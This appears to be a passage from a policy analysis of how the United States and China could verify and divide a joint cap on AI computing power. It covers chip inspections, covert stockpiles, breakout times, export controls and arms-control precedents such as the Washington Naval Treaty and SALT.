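| Subject | Method | What it can show | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle and commercial chips | Workload checks | Whether chips are serving users or training a model | Pilot stage |
| Data centres abroad | Site visits, location checks on chips | Where a chip is, but not who is using it | Visits yes, secure location checks no |
| Unreleased models | Sealed records, tests of declared models | Which models a company had on a given date, and roughly what they can do | Partly |
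| Transfers between companies | Interviews, resident auditors, code review | Shared staff or code, if somebody notices | Partly |

China could find most American data centres from satellite images and company announcements. Checking that the chips inside were still serving customers would be harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a fairly simple physical restriction in which inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users, since text needs little bandwidth, but training a model across groups would be difficult. Sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second. Training methods that exchange updates less often could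 weaken this restriction.

A more precise method re-runs a sample of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this could work between two hostile governments:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of the chips.
2. The data centre keeps those records and gives inspectors only their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
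3. The inspectors pick some of the records at random.
4. The data centre feeds those records into isolated computers, which repeat the calculations and report only the facts both governments have agreed to disclose.

Even a small sample can catch a large violation:

> chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of forbidden calculations)

If inspectors check one calculation in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching somebody who performs a thousand forbidden ones, and more than a 99 percent chance with 5,000. These figures assume that the recording devices capture everything and that inspectors can recognise training.

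False alarms are a bigger problem than the formula suggests. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened 5 million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce five false alarms every day. Inspectors would need a mutually accepted way to tell a software error from cheating, or the alarms could destroy the agreement.

Cankaya's design is a working draft. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of the re-running method on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Cost is less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate it at 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre.

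Inspectors could check the location of a chip abroad by measuring how quickly it answers a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so the method needs tamper-resistant chips. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China was still only recommending the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

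China would also worry that an American company had trained a much better model before the cap began. Cankaya suggests that developers give inspectors a hash of every model version they save during training. Inspectors couldn't learn anything about the model from the hash, but they could later check whether a disputed model matched one of the hashes they had been given. They would still need workload checks or interviews to discover a model the company had never registered.

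Transfers between American companies would probably be the hardest to verify. A trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive, and a researcher can explain a training method in a conversation. Scher suggests stationing auditors inside AI companies full time, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The auditors might notice that employees of rival companies had started working together, but would easily miss a few private meetings.

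### The same hidden chips in two different stocks

Suppose each country hid 500,000 H100e. That would equal 3.6 percent of the American stock and 25 percent of China's, but it would give both countries the same covert project. At 40 percent of rated speed, either could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. (China's run might take longer if it used Huawei chips, because developers get less out of them.)

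To rule out a project of that size, inspectors would have to account for 96.4 percent of American chips but only 75 percent of Chinese ones. An agreement that allowed the same percentage to go missing in both countries would therefore favour the United States:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of the stock | 210,000 H100e | 30,000 H100e |
| Time to train with 10^27 FLOP | 138 days | 2.6 years |

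China would have good reason to insist on an absolute limit instead. The United States would complain that outsiders know much less about China's total compute. The uncertainty about smuggling alone spans 1.3 million H100e, more than enough for two projects of 500,000 each.

If both countries were capped at 100,000 H100e, the percentages would be the same for each, but a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would be five times the permitted amount.

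### How fast a covert project would advance

Plan A assumes that inspectors could trace at least 98.5 percent of all existing chips, leaving a cautious allowance of 1.5 percent for untraced ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate of about 0.5 percent for the share of the world's computing power that a competent Chinese effort could divert. The AI Futures Project's 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The team thinks the United States could probably hide a similar amount, but has studied that case less closely.

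In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and a Chinese covert project has about 500,000. One reader asked why such a project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that the covert project would have far less computing power than its competitors. About half of the world's chips would be doing AI research, so the covert project would have 1/200 of their computing power.

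If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the calculation is:

> relative speed = √(500,000 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 1/14

The covert project would need about 14 years to make a year's worth of progress. The AI Futures Project similarly concludes that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

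But the project would be slow only compared with the rest of the world in 2029. It could still finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in two months and one of 10^28 in 19 months. If a run of either size was enough to produce a dangerous system, tracing 98.5 percent of the world's chips wouldn't provide much safety. The 14-year figure also depends on how many chips the rest of the world has. With the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, the same formula gives four and a half years.

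Continued chip production makes a covert project relatively slower but also harder to rule out. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for 97.5 percent of the world stock if it totaled 20 million H100e, and 99.75 percent if it totaled 200 million.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If those guesses are roughly right, perfect inspections would remove less than half of the danger.

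### What inspections would give away

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such intrusive inspections.

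*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this conflict is the main reason countries so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but too much monitoring could help a rival in a war. If the least monitoring that would reassure one country is more than the other can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even if both would be better off with one.

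The problem is smaller for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian equipment. Daley contrasts missile silos, which satellites can see, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall in between. They are large and easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking for a forbidden training run could also learn how quickly a country can gather its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

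Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first government becomes more afraid. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily break this loop, because analysis that detects more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected country can verify exactly what information leaves the site, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

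China would probably lose more than the United States from inspections of chips and factories. American companies already publish much of what an inspector would count, while Chinese secrecy hides weaknesses as well as strengths. CSIS describes deliberate secrecy as a likely part of China's strategy because it makes the country harder to predict. An accurate count of smuggled chips and memory would help Washington find the smugglers and identify the parts China needs most.

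The United States would probably lose more from inspections of models and research. It has better models and more unpublished methods, so a leak would help China more than a similar leak from a Chinese company would help the United States. Each side's demands would expose what the other most wants to protect. They might agree to a trade in which China opened its factories and the United States opened its data centres, but each would still have to trust the other to comply.

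*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much information different rules would reveal. Under the most open rules, companies publish their training methods but keep the finished models secret. Under the second set, isolated auditors see the methods and release only agreed reports. Under the most secretive rules, the auditors send out little more than an occasional yes or no.

| Rule | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world |
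|---|---|---|
| Published methods | 38% | 90% |
| Agreed reports | 24% | 40% |
| Yes or no only | 7% | 0% |

These are one forecaster's guesses, but they illustrate how steep the tradeoff could be. The table leaves out military sites. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that somebody would have to decide who inspects them. Exempting them would leave an obvious place for a covert project, but inspecting them would expose the secrets both governments guard most closely.

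### Warning without a limit

A less demanding agreement would reduce the burden of verification. Daley considers one in which the two countries could train models of any size but would have to declare large runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Each country would then be less likely to be surprised by the other.

The same notice would help the United States much more. In the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP run, China needs 205 days to match an American model that takes 21 days to train, so the United States would have to declare the run 184 days before training began for China to finish at the same time. The United States needs 81 days to match a Chinese model that takes 145 days to train, so it could learn of the run on the first day of training and still finish 64 days before China.

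Daley expects a leader to refuse even this agreement if it believes its temporary lead could become permanent, since giving a warning would weaken that advantage. Monitoring would also have to detect a training run while it is under way, because detection would come too late once the developer had copied the finished model.

Plan A tries to make a breakout less useful. New American data centres would go to Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones to Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country would probably destroy its chips abroad before its rival could seize them, so neither could count on keeping the computing power it had added under the deal. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

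The two governments could test monitoring equipment before agreeing on any of this. IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear tests, and these later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises.

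## Could US export controls continue alongside a joint cap?

Export controls could probably continue under a cap, as Western controls on sales to the Soviet Union did during the nuclear arms treaties. But keeping all of them would give China less reason to sign and to admit inspectors, so Washington might have to trade some away. Controls on finished chips look like the safest to relax, because the United States can count the chips it sells and stop selling within days. Relaxing controls on chipmaking machines and memory is riskier, since both would let China add chips faster after a breakout.

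### The controls in December 2026

The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy legally is Nvidia's H200, which counts as about one H100e, and each sale needs a US licence. Weaker chips are easier to get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If each has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, as the older H20 does, the orders total about 450,000 H100e.

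The November rule on rented computing power also tightened the controls on foundries. American rules treat an advanced processor as meant for an AI data centre unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries now have fewer ways to prove that a processor has another use when its designer isn't on an approved list. That should make it harder to repeat Huawei's indirect purchases from TSMC.

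The 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory remain in force, but ASML can still sell and service some older lithography machines in China. A bill called the MATCH Act would end both the sales and the servicing, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Congress may not take up the bill until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

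Other chip restrictions are closer to becoming law. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would tighten China's access to AI chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, congressional leaders agreed to include, among other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months. It would leave H200 sales to case-by-case licensing. If the act passed around the new year, American negotiators couldn't offer China Blackwells before mid-2028 unless Congress changed the law.

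### A year of H200 sales

In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed trade negotiations, so it showed that Washington was willing to bargain over chip controls. China did not accept any limit on AI in return. In January the US government began reviewing licence applications individually, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

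Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but that China required companies to keep most of their allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

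Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales come to about 80,000 chips.

Many more chips may be waiting at the border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Either the reported number is too high or Nvidia hasn't recorded most of the chips as sold.

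If the stockpile is real, it matters a lot for breakout, because the chips have no users to displace and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time. In the earlier example, China needed 205 days to complete a 10^27 FLOP run with 200,000 H100e. Adding all 600,000 H200s by the start of training would cut that to 96 days. If China needed 150 days to install them, the run would still finish in 164 days.

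### Why the United States might keep its controls

Export controls lengthen China's breakout time, but ordinary H200 sales would shorten it only modestly. If China used a tenth of its chip stock and all of Huawei's new output, breakout would take 128 days. Adding a million H200s to the national stock would reduce that to 116 days if China still used only a tenth of it. The danger is that Beijing might reserve the new chips for a breakout. If it used the whole million, it would need only 84 days, even without any new Huawei chips.

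Regular imports would also reduce the time the United States has to react during a long pause. In the simple version of Gan's model, China's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.9 after two years if it relies on its own factories. Importing another million H100e a year would bring it down to 8.8.

Selling China chipmaking machines and memory would have a more lasting effect than selling it chips. Suppose a treaty limits each country to 100,000 H100e, and China breaks out by adding everything its chipmakers produce. China would need about 110 days of training if its chipmakers produced at their 2026 rate, or 83 if foreign machines and memory doubled that rate. The United States would need 29. Buying chips up to the limit wouldn't change how long China needs, since the United States would stop deliveries as soon as it discovered the breakout.

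Export licences also record who bought the chips, which would give inspectors a starting point for counting them. The tracking required by the Chip Security Act would add to these records. The act was one of at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were pressing for in November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026).

But scarcity also makes smuggling more profitable, and smugglers leave as little evidence as they can. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing caused some of that increase by withholding permission for large imports while demand was growing.

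The controls would be most valuable if the deal collapsed. Washington can stop new sales quickly, but it can't take back what China has already bought. Sales of chipmaking machines would have even longer-lasting effects, because SMIC could use the machines for many years. If the United States dropped its controls on machines and later wanted to restore them, it would also have to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restore theirs, and companies that had regained their Chinese customers would lobby against it.

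### Why China might object

From Beijing's point of view, a cap combined with export controls would limit China both by agreement and by American law. If a treaty let both countries build up to 5 million H100e but the United States stopped China from buying enough chips to get there, the limits would be equal in the treaty but not in practice. The controls would matter less if the cap were below China's existing stock of about 2 million H100e, since China would then have to remove chips anyway.

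Chinese officials already describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). It would be hard to convince Beijing that the controls had nothing to do with the AI talks, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been one of the main American officials speaking about the talks.

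Another objection is that controls push China towards its own factories, which outsiders find harder to monitor than TSMC. The H200 episode only partly supports this. Beijing restricted imports even when Washington allowed them, so it probably wants its own chip industry regardless of American policy. But the United States had banned the H200 before, and a Chinese official who expected another ban would have good reason to keep buying from Huawei.

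Controls also make inspections riskier for China, since inspectors could learn which parts Huawei needs most and Washington could then restrict them. A company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that it held goods exported in violation of American law. The United States could promise not to use inspection data for enforcement, but China would have to trust that promise through several changes of president and Congress.

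### Three possible bargains

The next table shows how different terms would affect a run of 10^27 FLOP. As before, each country uses a tenth of its installed stock, prepares for 60 days, and adds new chips from its own suppliers if the terms let that supply continue.

| Terms | China's breakout | US breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Controls stay and H200 sales stop | 128 days | 65 days |
| One million monitored H200s, and China stops making AI chips | 156 days | 65 days |
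| One million H200s in stages, and Chinese production continues | 116 days | 65 days |
| Joint licensing, and chipmakers stop supplying both countries after a breakout | 205 days | 81 days |

The United States could sell China monitored chips in exchange for limits on China's chip production. China could get a million good chips this way and still take four weeks longer to break out, because its restarted factories would deliver hardly any new chips in time unless it had stockpiled parts. If the United States could also switch off the chips it had sold, China's breakout time would return to 205 days.

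That last feature would probably make the offer unacceptable to Beijing. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking and remote shutdown functions. Beijing also held back most of the H200s even when they required no concessions, so it seems unlikely to close its own production lines to get more. It might be more interested if the United States also limited its own new chips, which would raise the American breakout time from 65 days to 81.

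The United States could ease its export controls in stages, releasing 250,000 H200s when China declared its stock, another 250,000 when inspectors had visited its factories, and the rest after a year without serious discrepancies. China's breakout time would fall from 128 days to 125, then 122, and finally 116.

The United States would lose 12 days of warning but might learn enough from inspections to more than make up for it. Uncertainty about smuggled chips alone creates a 17-day range in estimates of China's breakout time, from 118 to 135 days. Inspectors wouldn't remove all of that uncertainty, but even halving it would help American planners considerably. Chips, which wear out in a few years, are a better first concession than chipmaking machines, which would speed up Chinese production long after the inspectors had left.

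China would worry that the United States might stop delivering chips. Nvidia's shipments ended less than a year after Trump decided to allow H200 sales. Beijing might therefore ask for a large first delivery, or for chips to be held in a third country until it had met each condition.

Under joint licensing, every new AI chip, whether from TSMC or SMIC, would need approval from both governments, much as in Plan A. If chipmakers honoured the system during a breakout, neither country would get new chips, and the breakout times would be 81 and 205 days. If each government seized its usual supply, the times would return to 65 and 128 days. Seizure is more plausible for China, because SMIC is on its territory, whereas Taiwan's government could refuse to supply an American breakout, though it would be taking a big risk with its main protector.

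The licensing rules would also determine how fast the two countries' chip stocks converged. If each country received 10 million H100e in a year, the United States could then complete the same run in 72 days and China in 84, even without further chips. Sharing new chips equally would therefore remove most of the American head start within a year. The United States would also be giving China a veto over the American chip supply. It already has much of that power over China, so it would gain far less than China from the exchange.

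### The Cold War precedent

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. These controls didn't prevent the SALT agreement of 1972, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 or START in 1991. In 1987 it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary, with help from a Norwegian company, had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress demanded sanctions on Toshiba, but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev still signed the missile treaty that December.

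CoCom restricted computers and machine tools, while the arms control treaties limited missiles. The Soviet Union could build its own missiles and had roughly as many as the United States, so it didn't need CoCom lifted to take part in the treaties as an equal. With AI, a cap would limit the same chips that US export controls restrict, and China has far fewer of them than the United States.

SALT also relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, so Moscow could sign without opening its factories to Americans. An AI chip cap would probably need inspectors from the start. CoCom therefore shows that rivals can sign a treaty while one restricts trade with the other, but it is little evidence of whether China would let inspectors into an industry that the United States was trying to hold back.

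### Would either government make the trade?

No senior official on either side appears to have publicly offered to trade export controls for limits on AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Several Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, pressed Trump at a news conference about his dealings with Xi during the September summit (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). A president who offered China more chips would therefore face opposition from both parties.

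Bessent has been slightly more flexible. He told CNBC in November that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its economic relationship with China without cutting it off, according to AsiaOne. But he also wanted proper chip restrictions, and he took the shortage of Chinese orders for H200s as a sign that China was trying to build its own chips. If he is right, offering H200s now gives the United States little leverage. Offering Blackwells would give it more, but Congress may soon rule that out.

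China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the November rule, but also called for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It didn't mention accepting limits in return. The state broadcaster had earlier asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition. That request may be a better guide to what Beijing wants, because it implies that some controls could stay if the two governments agreed on their purpose.

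Among proposals from outside government, Plan A comes closest to a real exchange, because joint control of new chips would have to replace at least part of the American licensing system. American negotiators would still have to choose which controls to give up. They would probably find it easier to defend selling chips they could count than selling machines that make more chips.

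## What terms would each side regard as fair?

China would probably call equal ceilings fair, while the United States would prefer ceilings proportional to what each country already has. With 14 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China, equal ceilings could lower the US limit by 6 million H100e and raise China's by the same amount, compared with proportional ones. Under either rule, the two countries would not be able to break out equally fast as long as American companies could still get new chips.

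### What the two governments have asked for

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Its recent statements are less specific but consistent with this. In September 2026, when a reporter asked about American calls for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China puts equal emphasis on development and security and wants a "just and equitable" system of governance (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Two weeks later, Guo linked the new dialogue with Washington to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In October, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for joint discussion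 of rules that would apply worldwide and promote "common prosperity" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

None of these statements mentions chips, but they would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that allowed China a seventh of the American total.

American officials have mostly talked about staying ahead. Vice President JD Vance said the United States leads in AI and the administration "plans to keep it that way" (quoted in Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The R Street Institute warns that other countries could use American limits to catch up with or overtake the United States.

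Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* broadly supports the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal, but objects that it would bring China close to parity with the United States in both chips and methods. If the deal then collapsed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. Forethought would prefer a version that did more to preserve the current balance.

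Friedman thinks these positions may not overlap. Washington is most likely to reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserve a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections could help catch cheating, but they wouldn't settle a disagreement about the terms themselves.

### Four ways to divide the same chips

Suppose the two countries agree to hold their combined total at 16 million H100e and disagree only about how to divide it. As in the earlier example, each prepares for 60 days and then uses a tenth of its chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The last column adds all of Nvidia's 2026 output to the American run and all of Huawei's to the Chinese one. The times assume that China has as many chips as its ceiling allows.

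| Standard | US ceiling | China's ceiling | Who cuts, who may grow | Breakout without new chips (US / China) | Breakout with new chips (US / China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings | 8 million | 8 million | US cuts 6 million, China may add 6 million | 96 / 96 days | 66 / 90 days |
| Proportional to present stocks | 14 million | 2 million | Neither | 81 / 205 days | 65 / 128 days |
| Population | 3.1 million | 12.9 million | US cuts 10.9 million, China may add 10.9 million | 153 / 82 days | 67 / 80 days |
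| Size of economy | 9.6 million | 6.4 million | US cuts 4.4 million, China may add 4.4 million | 90 / 105 days | 66 / 95 days |
| Equal breakout times | 8 million | 8 million | As for equal ceilings | 96 / 96 days | No division works |

Equal ceilings are the simplest to explain and the closest to China's stated principles. But China's factories make only about 1.1 million H100e a year, so without relief from export controls China would need more than five years to fill the gap, even if no chips wore out.

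Proportional ceilings require neither side to cut its stock in this example, but they become harsher for China if the total has to fall. If each country halved its stock, the United States would need 101 days to break out and China 349, so China's lag would double from 124 days to 248.

A population standard resembles the argument in climate negotiations that every person should have the same right to emit. No American government is likely to agree to it, because it would make the United States scrap more than three-quarters of its chips and give China the faster breakout if neither country could get new chips.

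Economic need sounds more moderate, but the two governments would have to agree on how to measure it. The United States accounts for about 60 percent of the two countries' combined output at market exchange rates, the figure in the table. Adjusting for lower prices in China cuts the American share to about 43 percent, or 6.9 million H100e. Washington could also propose counting actual use. Corvino estimates that China needs only about 431,000 H100e to run its existing AI services, so American negotiators could argue that 2 million is already plenty.

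### Why equal chips need not mean equal breakout times

Factories make the biggest difference. With Nvidia's output available to the United States, China would be 24 days behind even if each country kept 8 million H100e. A lower equal ceiling would be worse for China. If each country could keep only 2 million H100e, the United States would scrap 12 million, but its breakout would take 67 days instead of the current 65, while China would still need 128 days.

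No division of the 16 million chips would equalise breakout times. Even if China had all of them, the United States would need 67 days and China 76. This assumes that Taiwan keeps delivering and that every new chip is put to use immediately, so the real American time would be longer. To equalise breakout times, an agreement would have to limit chip production as well as stocks.

If chip production stopped, the two countries would still differ in preparation, engineering skill and chip quality. Suppose each has 8 million H100e and can't get more. China's government moves faster, so China prepares in 30 days while the United States takes 60. But China relies on Huawei chips that achieve 22 percent of their rated speed, while the American chips achieve 40 percent.

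| Training run | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 64 days | 37 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 96 days | 96 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 422 days | 688 days |

The two differences happen to cancel out for the middle run. For a run ten times smaller, China finishes almost a month earlier, and for one ten times larger, the United States finishes almost nine months earlier. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to be dangerous, but the governments would have to agree on a size before they could agree on equal breakout times.

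Electricity could also upset the balance, because removing the 6 million chips would leave the United States with unused powered space, while China would be filling its own.

### Battleships at 5:5:3

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted less. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

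Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, not 60, because they expected to fight the American Pacific and Atlantic fleets one after the other. If the United States had ten battleships and split them evenly, a 70 percent ratio would give Japan seven ships against five in the first battle. At 60 percent, six would face five, and the staff doubted that enough of them would survive to win the second battle. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted 60 percent anyway. Japan had only about 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States, and Katō expected to lose an arms race against a much larger economy.

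In return for accepting unequal ceilings, Japan also got an agreement that none of the three powers would build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific. An American fleet would then have had to fight near Japan without a well-defended base nearby, which made Japan the strongest naval power in its own region.

Many Japanese officers still saw the ratio as an insult. Opponents of the treaty, known as the Fleet Faction, campaigned for parity with the United States. In 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had just accepted further naval limits. The next year a former American codebreaker revealed in a book that his office had read Japan's telegrams during the Washington conference. The American negotiators had therefore known the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

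In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. It demanded equal ceilings at a conference in London a year later, walked out when the others refused, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

### From unequal to equal limits on nuclear missiles

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to unequal limits. Their interim agreement froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the numbers each side had or was building, about 1,700 for the United States and up to 2,350 for the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon's negotiators accepted the lower number because the agreement left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had far more, and because American missiles could already carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

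Senator Henry Jackson thought this was a bad trade. The Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads than the American ones once Soviet engineers had learned to fit them with multiple warheads. The United States would then lose its technological advantage while the Soviet Union still had more missiles. Congress approved the agreement with an amendment from Jackson that asked the president not to accept a future treaty that set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

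Two years later, in Vladivostok, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept equal totals. The Senate never voted on it, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries mostly observed it until 1986. START, in 1991, also set equal totals. Equal totals still allowed real differences between the two forces. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States didn't have, and critics in the Senate complained about that too.

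### Which lessons carry over

Both cases suggest that politicians judge a treaty largely by its headline numbers. Jackson wouldn't accept better technology as compensation for fewer launchers, and the Fleet Faction wouldn't accept a safer Pacific as compensation for fewer battleships. A Chinese leader who agreed to a 7:1 ratio would probably face the same complaint, even if other terms made up for it.

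Under Jackson's rule, the United States should not accept limits that leave it with less than its rival. Applied to AI, that would rule out ceilings based on population, which would give China more, but it would allow equal ceilings. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where equal ceilings might be easier to defend than they seem. But Jackson was trying to end an American deficit, and equal ceilings on AI would require today's senators to give up a lead.

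The naval treaty also offers an argument for unequal ceilings that China might find persuasive. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had seen American factories and thought the ratio suited Japan, because without a treaty the United States could have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. Similarly, a frozen ratio of 7 to 1 is bad for Beijing, but the gap could widen without a freeze, since Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's.

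Other parts of the history apply poorly to AI. The nuclear rivals had roughly similar forces, so the ceiling of 2,400 was close to what each already had, while equal AI ceilings would require one side to scrap millions of chips or let the other catch up. Extra warheads were of little use once each country could destroy the other, but extra chips continue to generate income and speed up research. Battleships and missiles have no civilian use, whereas a low ceiling on chips could hold back a whole economy, so China's appeals to development have more force than Japan's appeals to prestige.

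### Notice before leaving

The two governments could try to slow down the faster side instead of changing the ceilings. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members could leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is as long as the fastest data centre construction so far, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that started building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

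Four months is a short notice period for a treaty, longer than only about 28 percent of those in a sample of 86 international agreements. START required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three.

The notice could nearly equalize American and Chinese breakout times if only the United States had to give it, though Finke didn't design it for that purpose. Suppose China could start its own breakout as soon as the notice arrived. With present stocks and no new chips, China would finish the 10^27 run on day 205. The United States would start on day 122 and finish on day 203.

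That near-tie depends on the United States doing nothing during the notice period. If it spent the four months preparing, it could begin training on day 122 and finish on day 143, two months ahead of China. The notice would have to last about six months to remove that lead. If China had to give the same four months' notice, the United States could finish its run before China was free to start. Equal notice periods would therefore favour the faster country, but the Senate would probably object to unequal ones. Neither kind of notice period would stop a country from leaving in secret.

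### Ceilings that converge

A cap could start from present stocks and move towards equality. Suppose the American ceiling falls by a million H100e a year and the Chinese one rises by a million. Without new chips during the breakout, the times would be:

| Years after signing | US ceiling | China's ceiling | US breakout | China's breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 million | 2 million | 81 days | 205 days |
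| 3 | 11 million | 5 million | 86 days | 118 days |
| 6 | 8 million | 8 million | 96 days | 96 days |

The United States wouldn't need to scrap working chips, since it could leave some worn-out ones unreplaced. China would have more trouble matching its ceiling. If a fifth of its chips wore out each year, its factories' current output would leave it with only about 3.7 million H100e after three years, so it would need to import chips or make more.

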